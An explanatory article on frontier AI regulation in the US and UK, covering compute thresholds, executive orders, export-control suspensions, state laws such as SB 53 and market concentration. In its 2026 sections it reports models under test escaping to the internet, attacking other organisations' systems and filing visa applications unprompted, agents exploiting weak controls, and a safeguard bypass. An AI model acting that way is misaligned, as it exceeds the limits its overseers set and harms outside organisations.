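# Frontier AI regulation in the United States and United Kingdom, and the concentration of AI capability in a few firms

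## Frontier AI models and the powers a regulator needs

Frontier AI regulation is the law and policy that governs the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that train them. Between 2023 and 2025, neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had a national statute written for such models. Both relied on general law, executive action and promises from the companies, while a few firms controlled most of the chips, cloud capacity, data and money needed for a new model. Some people want binding duties on developers, some think existing law and voluntary cooperation work better, and others want action against the concentration itself. Judging between these positions requires some knowledge of how companies make the models and the powers a public body needs to oversee them.

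### What counts as a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The same model can write text and code, answer questions and be built into thousands of products, unlike a system that only recommends videos.

The white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had contributors from universities, think tanks and AI companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It defines a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model (one trained on broad data, which people can adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Its examples include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control. The definition uses "could" because many of the precautions the paper proposes apply before anyone knows what a model can do. The paper also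 acknowledges that the definition is too imprecise for use in regulation.

Other definitions are easier to apply. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, counts a model as frontier if it ranked in the top five by training computation when it was released, so the threshold rises every year. California's statute SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a fixed threshold, covering foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models" based on a classified test of their hacking ability rather than a computation threshold. A model trained with relatively little computation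 but very good at breaking into computers could therefore be covered by the federal order but not by the Californian statute.

The best-known builders of frontier models in late 2026 are four American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Elon Musk's xAI and Chinese companies such as Alibaba also train large models. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a report in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, counted 44 models from the four American companies during the year up to 18 November: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta. That count includes light, cheap versions for routine work, and two products can share one model. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on the same day. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic restricts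 who may use it. A regulator would have to decide whether to count them as one model or two.

### From chips to users

Producing a frontier model starts with specialised chips, called accelerators, that carry out many multiplications in parallel. Nvidia is a major supplier of these chips, which go into data centres. Cloud companies rent out data-centre capacity to developers that do not own enough. The developer then gathers data, mostly text, code and images, and trains the model on it. The finished model reaches people through the developer's own app, through a paid connection that lets other companies' software send it requests, or as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Other firms build applications on the model, and most users reach it through those applications.

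The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a discussion paper from a British research body, divides this chain into layers for data and compute, the model, the host and the application. It recommends oversight at each layer, partly because a fault in one widely used model can spread to everything built on it. Few companies can afford the early stages. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the training cost of the most advanced models at hundreds of millions of dollars, about half of it for chips. Running a finished model costs far less, as Anderljung and colleagues point out, so many more people can misuse a frontier model than can make one. This gives regulators a reason to focus on the early stages, where there are few companies to watch.

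A few firms hold most of the market at several of these stages, and some work at more than one, which economists call vertical integration. Google designs chips, sells cloud capacity and trains the Gemini models. *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026) reports that by November Google was supplying its chips to nearly 100 outside customers, and that Apple had agreed to base its own future models on Gemini. Nvidia, a chip designer, agreed in September to buy Hugging Face, the main site where developers share open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. The purchase still needs regulators' approval.

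### Training compute and the 10^26 line

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters or weights. Training exposes the model to data and adjusts those numbers over and over. Each adjustment takes many small arithmetic steps, such as a multiplication or an addition, and training compute is the total number of those steps over the whole process. Four quantities determine it:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds of training

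*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed. At that rate, the chip would need roughly 10,000 years to perform 10^26 operations.

A cluster of 100,000 newer chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, has a peak of 10^20 operations a second. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. If they achieve 35% of the peak, or 3.5 × 10^19 operations a second, they would complete 10^26 operations in about 2.86 million seconds, or 33 days.

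Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of several well-known models. The third column below shows how long the cluster in the example would take to do the same work.

| Model | Estimated operations | Time on the example cluster | Above 10^26? | Epoch's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 7 days | No | Low precision |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 6.4 × 10^25 | 21 days | No | Low precision |
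| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10^26 | 50 days | Probably | Speculative |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 | 152 days | Yes | High precision |

GPT-4 falls short of the 10^26 threshold by a factor of nearly five, and Grok-3 exceeds it by about the same factor. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed the threshold.

The threshold of 10^26 total operations entered American policy in October 2023 through President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which required companies to report on models above it. President Trump cancelled the order in January 2025, a month before Grok-3's release. No model in Epoch's data that was released while the order was in force had therefore exceeded the threshold, although the reporting duty also covered training that was planned or under way. The order set a separate threshold for computing clusters,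 a theoretical peak speed of 10^20 operations a second, which is exactly the peak speed of the example cluster.

Outsiders estimated most of these figures. Epoch worked out GPT-4's compute from the hardware and the duration of training. Where a developer discloses too little for that, Epoch often infers compute from test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4 ranges from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so an outsider cannot say for certain whether a 10^26 rule would cover that model. The developer can, and perhaps the company that supplied the chips can too, which is why a compute threshold normally comes with a duty to report.

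Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter. Compute is easy to calculate, and developers can estimate it before training starts. It also tracks cost, so a threshold leaves small companies out of scope. Compute correlates loosely with capability, but the correlation weakens as algorithms become more efficient. They would therefore use a threshold to decide which models to examine further, then choose safeguards based on tests of what each model can do.

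Legislators must also decide which computation counts toward a model's total. SB 53 counts the main training run and any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning used to improve the model afterwards. Heim and Koessler would count the main run alone, because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the computation when they wrote, and customers often do further fine-tuning on their own copies. The choice affects how many models a regulator must handle, and that number is growing either way. The 2025 paper *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 81 models trained with more than 10^26 operations by the end of 2028.

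### Who can enforce a rule, and who can cancel it

A duty to report safety tests can appear in four kinds of instrument, with very different force in each.

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. It binds companies directly, and regulators, prosecutors or courts enforce it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that, under SB 53, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Only the legislature can repeal a statute, but American courts can strike down one that breaches the constitution, and federal law can displace state law (preemption). British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament.

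A regulation, in the narrow sense, is a rule that an agency or minister writes under authority from a statute. It binds companies as a statute does. The agency or minister can withdraw it by following the required procedure, and a court can annul it if it goes beyond the authority the statute gave. In the wider sense, as in "AI regulation", the word covers the whole system of rules.

An executive order is an instruction from the US president to federal agencies. It can bind companies only where a statute already lets an agency act. Biden's order directed the commerce secretary to demand reports under the Defense Production Act, an older law on industry and national defence. The next president can revoke an order with a signature, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that Trump revoked Biden's on 20 January 2025, his first day in office.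 An order may also require nothing of companies. Order 14409 invites developers to give the government early access to their models and says that this provision does not authorise a licensing scheme. A law firm's note on Mondaq told clients that the order placed no new legal obligation on them.

No regulator can enforce a company's voluntary commitment as such, and the company can rewrite or abandon it, but a legislature can give it legal force. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes the law as an attempt to convert voluntary commitments into public accountability. California can penalize a company that breaks its framework, but it has much less control over how demanding the framework is, because the statute lists the topics to cover and the company writes the content.

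### Before release and after harm

Some rules apply before a model is released to the public. The mildest require a developer to notify the government or publish a document. Stricter ones require particular tests, and the strictest forbid release until a regulator approves. SB 53 is near the mild end. It requires a developer to publish a report on a new model by the time it releases the model, but does not require approval.

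Liability applies after harm has occurred, when someone who has been harmed sues and a court may order the developer to pay. Nobody has to predict the harm, and a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to take care. But the claimant must prove what caused the injury, and the developer must have enough money to cover it, which is doubtful for a disaster on the scale that Anderljung and colleagues consider.

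Their strongest reason for acting early is that some releases are irreversible. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers only. Within a week other people had posted them on several websites, and no penalty could have brought the copies back. A rule that takes effect only at release can also come too late, because thieves can steal a model before then and the developer may already be using it internally. SB 53 addresses part of this by requiring large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

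### The five powers

Anderljung and colleagues proposed three building blocks for regulation: safety standards, visibility into what developers are doing, and a means of securing compliance. These can be divided into five narrower powers. If no public body holds a given power over a frontier developer, there is a regulatory gap. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has all five in its work on medicines and high-risk medical devices, as the Ada Lovelace Institute describes that work.

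| Power | What the FDA can do | The equivalent for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Learn that it exists | Developers need clearance before they test a product on people | Notice of a large training run or a new model |
| Examine it | Inspect a company's data, processes and systems at will | Access to the model and its test results, with or without the developer's consent |
| Set a standard | Require more evidence for riskier and more novel products | Required tests, security measures or limits on risk |
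| Be told of incidents | Collect reports of failures and adverse effects in a central registry | Prompt reports of stolen weights, loss of control or serious misuse |
| Stop or penalise | Refuse approval and impose substantial fines | Block or withdraw a release, or fine the developer |

A regulator has a power only if the developer cannot refuse its use. Under Order 14409, federal officials may examine a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners, but only if the developer has chosen to take part. Officials may learn a great deal this way, but they cannot require an examination. A regulator also needs money and staff. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted in 2023 that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority had more than 1,000 staff and revenue of £140 million, and it wanted any AI regulator to have funding on at least that scale.

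The comparison with medicines is imperfect because a frontier model has no fixed list of uses. A drug treats a known condition in a known group of patients, so a trial can measure whether it works and whom it harms. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, concludes that FDA-style checks suit finished applications far better than base models, because nobody can identify all of a base model's possible harms in advance. It suggests that financial regulators' approach to systemic risk may be a better guide. The Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledged the same difficulty but still recommended requiring approval for the model itself, which it considered the most obvious point at which risks can spread.

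That dispute is mainly about standards and the power to block a release. A regulator can learn about a training run, inspect a company's test results or receive an incident report without having a complete list of harms. Someone can also agree that the law does not give regulators a particular power and still deny that government should have it, because that depends on the power's drawbacks and whether a regulator would use it well.

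## United States federal oversight since 2023

### General law in 2023

OpenAI had no duty to tell any federal agency before it released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The closest thing to a general regulator was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law across most of the economy. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

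The FTC would have a simple deception case against a developer that advertised safety tests it had never run. An unfairness claim fits frontier models less well. If someone used a model to build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, most of the people hurt would never have used the model, and the FTC would have to show that releasing it was likely to cause the injury, even though someone else committed the crime.

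The FTC can collect information more easily than it can punish. It can send a company under investigation a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. In the summer of 2023, it was investigating how OpenAI gathered data and whether ChatGPT had published false information, according to *FTC investigating OpenAI on ChatGPT data collection and publication of false information*. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets the agency order companies to answer questions for a study, even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. The FTC used that section in January 2024 to question five companies about their AI partnerships and gave them 45 days to reply. In September 2025, it opened another inquiry, into chatbots and children, which Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025) called a rare rebuke from the Trump administration over AI safety.

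For a first violation of Section 5, the FTC can usually obtain only an order governing the company's future conduct, with fines if the company breaks it. In December 2023 the agency barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, because its system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Like most federal law on AI, the order applied to a company that used the technology.

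In April 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the Justice Department's civil rights division, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission jointly announced that their existing powers covered automated systems. A bank that rejects a loan applicant based on a model's output must still give the applicant its reasons. An employer that screens candidates with a model must still obey discrimination law, and the maker of a diagnostic tool built on a model may need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration. These duties apply to whoever uses the model for a regulated purpose. No agency could have required OpenAI to test before release whether GPT-4 would help someone break into a computer network, because that is a general ability of the model that no sector regulator oversees.

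### The July 2023 commitments

The Biden administration first tried to fill this gap with promises. On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Most of them concerned the models:

- to test models before release, partly with independent experts, for risks such as help with biological weapons and hacking
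- to share information about risks with one another and with governments
- to protect unreleased model weights against theft, including theft by insiders
- to make it easy for outsiders to find and report flaws
- to develop ways, such as watermarks, of marking AI-generated sound and images
- to publish reports on what new models can and cannot do

The other two promises were to support research on social risks such as bias and loss of privacy, and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Adobe, made similar promises that September, as The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* reported.

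The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than those already on the market, so GPT-4 was exempt. The text set no minimum test or pass mark and made nobody responsible for checking compliance. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. The FTC could in principle treat a false public claim about the commitments as deception, but the promise to test for risks is so loose that almost any testing would satisfy it.

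### Executive Order 14110 and the reports to Commerce

Biden made some of this compulsory on 30 October 2023, when he signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 4.2 required the commerce secretary to demand ongoing reports from any company that was training a large "dual-use foundation model" or intended to. The company had to report its current and planned training and the security around it, who held the model's weights and how it protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous.

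Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA and proteins. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower because these models are much smaller. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would reach it in 48 minutes. Some developers crossed it. For example, the start-up EvolutionaryScale used about 10^24 operations to train ESM3, a protein model it released in June 2024.

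The reporting duty drew its legal force from the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act lets the government question companies about their industries, and anyone who wilfully refuses to answer risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Commerce had long used it to survey manufacturers, but critics objected that Congress had not written it to supervise commercial software. Biden used a different law for foreign customers of American cloud companies, invoking emergency economic powers in a message to Congress. By the end of January 2024, the reporting duty was in effect and Commerce had drafted a rule requiring cloud companies to report foreign developers training the most powerful models, according to Mobile World Live's *US sets AI safety test rules*.

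The order let the government learn about very large training runs and read the developers' test results, but gave it no power to require a particular test or to delay a release if the results were bad.

The first reports came through one-off surveys. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, proposed requiring companies to report every quarter on any training run above 10^26 operations, or any sufficiently large computing cluster, that they had under way or planned for the next six months. Companies would then have 30 days to answer questions from BIS. BIS expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies. The public comment period closed in October, and BIS had not issued a final rule when Biden left office in January 2025.

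Trump revoked the order that month through section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, which also cancelled other Biden orders, according to a note to the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile. Within days, he also ordered his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under the revoked order (Federal Register, 2025). The instruction to collect reports lapsed, along with the two compute thresholds and the duty to hand over test results. The proposals for quarterly reports and for cloud companies no longer had the order they were based on.

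### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

One body from the Biden years survived, the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department announced it in November 2023 as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the institute access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, its staff and their British counterparts tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

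In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He told CAISI to focus on demonstrable risks, such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, and on foreign rivals' AI systems. It remained responsible for making voluntary testing agreements with American developers.

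Under one of those agreements, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and in 2025 found two previously unknown security flaws. An attacker who exploited both and also tricked the model could have taken over the user's session. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI could test the product only because OpenAI had agreed. Congress has not given the centre power to demand access to a model, set binding standards or delay a release, and a developer can legally refuse to sign an agreement.

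In September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". By October, CAISI had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

### The voluntary framework and the Fable suspension

Order 14409 of June 2026 gave the most sensitive testing to the security agencies. The text in the Federal Register puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of the scheme for early access to frontier models, and gives the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, only a consulting role. Participating companies work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who receive a model before the public does, so that operators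 of critical infrastructure can repair their systems first.

The administration finished the framework for this scheme in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but did not publish it. On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still secret in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic facts that outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether participating developers may still share models with other governments.

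Conner's title calls this voluntary scheme "de facto" licensing. That description makes more sense in light of a letter Anthropic received from the Commerce Department on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order. The letter barred the company from giving any foreign national access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

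Commerce used an "is informed" letter under export-control law. Such a letter notifies one named company that it needs a licence for certain exports, and takes effect immediately, without public consultation (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Commerce had already used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, so the ban could reach people in California.

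The two sides gave different accounts of the danger. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military-intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had shown officials how to bypass Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not settle the dispute.

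Lawyers doubted that the letter was valid. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two new claims in it: that a model itself, rather than its weights or code, is controlled technology, and that letting someone use a model over the internet is an export. BIS had advised industry in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. An essay for the Harvard Law Review adds that one of the two provisions Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users from a limited set of countries, while the letter covered foreigners from everywhere. Rozenshtein, who was more sympathetic to the government, thought the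 legal theory at least plausible for the most dangerous outputs, since the regulations define technology broadly enough to include information needed to carry out a cyberattack.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to cancel the directive. On 26 June Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the ban on Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls altogether. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributed the withdrawal to safeguards Anthropic had added. In July the head of BIS told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

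For 18 days, the federal government suspended a frontier model already on general sale, with no published standard for doing so. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another company limited the launch of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Anthropic said that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

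### The White House Accord

In the summer of 2026, the companies disclosed security incidents caused by their own tests. OpenAI said in July that its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and got into other organisations' systems. Meta also disclosed an incident.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and attempts to enter other systems, during both training and use. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should then do the same. A committee of independent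 board members should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The outside audit is a firmer commitment than any the companies made in 2023, when they offered to let independent experts help test their models. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor and sets no method, which leaves both choices to the companies. The audit reports go to each company's board. In 2023 the companies also promised to share information about risks with governments, but none of the Accord's four layers provides for this. The Accord does say that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

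### Incident reports and the FTC investigation

The government had learned of most of these incidents because the companies chose to disclose them. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had complained in June that the country had no clear and formal way to find out when something went wrong with an advanced model. His bill would require a report within seven days, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The same problem appeared when an Anthropic model under test submitted a visa application through the State Department's public website in May and 19 more in August. The department learned of the first one months later, from Anthropic.

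On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for handling control incidents, which they define as incidents in which an AI agent, without instruction from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that break the limits set for it. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* contrasts this with an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which the computer system is the target. The agencies advise developers to assume in their planning that agents will often find and exploit weak points in their controls. They also advise developers to report incidents and near misses to CAISI and the NSA. This reporting is voluntary, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, apart from any duty a company already has under general cybersecurity law.

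Officials have since used stronger language. On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI. Later that month, Clayton said it was considering compulsory incident reports, as MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reported. The Force has also described reporting as a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* relays that statement but found no mention of how anyone would check compliance or what would happen to a company that did not report. Because no statute or penalty backs the statement, a developer can lawfully refuse to comply with it.

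The FTC can act against AI companies under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bars unfair or deceptive practices. On 30 September it confirmed that it had been investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies since the summer over risks to consumers. It did not say then whether it had found any violation, as Keith (2026) noted in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The demands are compulsory, and the FTC can ask a court to enforce them. To win a case, it would still have to show that a company's conduct violated Section 5. If an agent breaks into another company's server, the developer may have harmed a business without misleading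 any customer, although a published claim that its test environments were secure could give the FTC a deception case.

### Four releases under federal law

The table shows how the five powers apply to a release at each stage, counting only what a developer could not lawfully refuse. The last column is for a hypothetical new American frontier model released in December 2026.

| Power | GPT-4, March 2023 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | New model, December 2026 |
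|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn that it exists | No | Only above 10^26 operations | No | No |
| Examine it | Company documents, through an FTC investigation | The same, plus safety-test results above 10^26 operations | Company documents, through an FTC investigation | Company documents, through an FTC investigation |
| Set a standard | No | No | No | No |
| Be told of incidents | No general duty | No general duty | Material cyberattacks only | No general duty; officials claim one without a stated penalty |
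| Stop or penalise | FTC action against unfair or deceptive conduct | FTC action | FTC action | FTC action, and an export-control letter of doubtful legality |

Order 14110 was in force when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the model probably fell below the order's reporting threshold, like the other models in Epoch AI's data from that period, so the government learned little about it through the order. The US institute saw some test results because Anthropic had voluntarily given the model to AISI in Britain before release, and AISI voluntarily passed on its findings.

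The 2023 executive order on AI had been revoked ten months before Google released Gemini 3 Pro. The FTC could require Google to explain how it protected young users, under an open inquiry into chatbots and children, but that inquiry did not cover hacking or weapons. Since December 2023, securities law has required listed companies such as Google's parent, Alphabet, to tell investors about a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material. A theft of model weights might qualify. The rule did not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, which were private companies in 2025.

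The December 2026 column understates what officials know in practice, because developers now show them models before release and the Fable suspension gives companies a strong reason to cooperate. The suspension relied on an export-control statute that Congress passed in 2018, so Commerce could have tried the same argument against GPT-4. It has used the argument only once, and a court may still reject it. Bills such as the FRONTIER Act would give the commerce secretary an explicit emergency power, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still listed them as proposals in November. Even if courts accept the export-control argument, it applies only when foreigners have access to a model. If a developer kept a dangerous model inside the company and let only American staff use it, Commerce could not stop it by withholding an export licence.

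## State frontier AI laws and the dispute over a national standard

Congress has not passed a law specifically for frontier AI developers, but states can regulate any company that offers a model to people in the state. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws. Since 2025, the Trump administration and some members of Congress have tried to override state AI laws, and the main House bill on frontier safety has become the centre of that dispute.

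### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

California's legislature passed the first of these bills, SB 1047, in August 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, ensure that it could be shut down completely, and write a safety protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as a weapon that kills many people or a cyberattack that does at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure.

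The bill would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers would have judged that risk themselves, without an official's advance approval, and the state's attorney general could have sued if their judgement was careless. Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it would apply the same strict standards to a large model whether people used it for critical decisions or basic tasks. Newsom did not think California had to wait for the federal government, and wrote that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress failed to act.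 He asked a group of academics to advise on that approach.

A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations but does not ban unreasonably risky releases or require audits. He was evidently willing to accept a rule based on size once the duties were lighter.

### The laws that followed

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law. The table compares both laws with the bill that Newsom vetoed.

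| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with annual revenue above $500 million | Mainly frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| What they publish | Safety protocol and audit report, with redactions | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Safety framework and information about models |
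| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | For the most serious violations, 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | None | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

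SB 53 requires developers to report incidents to California and lets the state fine them. It gives the state only limited power to learn that a model exists, because developers need not announce training runs, and California cannot demand access to a model. New York's law also creates an office for frontier developers within the state's Department of Financial Services, so a dedicated group of officials will read the companies' filings.

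The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an official guide to a federal bill, groups Illinois's SB 315 with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as closely related laws on frontier safety.

In 2026 California also legislated on those who check AI companies, with SB 813 on independent verifiers and AB 1405 on auditors. Both began as bills in 2025. The original SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify models, and given certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. The original AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report misconduct to that agency.

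### Federal attempts to override the states

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, promoted a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. The moratorium would have taken funding away from states that enforced such laws, according to *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025). On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, also failed, according to *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026).

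President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered "onerous", and cut off the states with those laws from federal broadband programme money not needed for building networks. The order itself could not cancel any state law, because the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to do that.

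The administration could still put pressure on legislators. Utah's HB 286, sponsored by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, covered developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and placed its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue of at least $500 million. These larger developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. Companies whose chatbots had a million monthly users and were likely to attract children would also have needed a child protection plan. A House committee approved the bill with no votes against it.

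On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Opposing the White House did little harm to Fiefia, the bill's sponsor, among Republican voters. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%.

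Colorado also scaled back its AI law, although it did not target frontier models. The AI Act of 2024 regulated systems that make important decisions about people, and xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a law that mainly requires giving people notice.

In a legislative framework published on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It opposed a new federal body with power to write rules for AI in general, preferring existing agencies and industry-led standards (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). Under the framework, states could keep laws that apply to everyone, such as those protecting consumers and children, and decide where data centres go.

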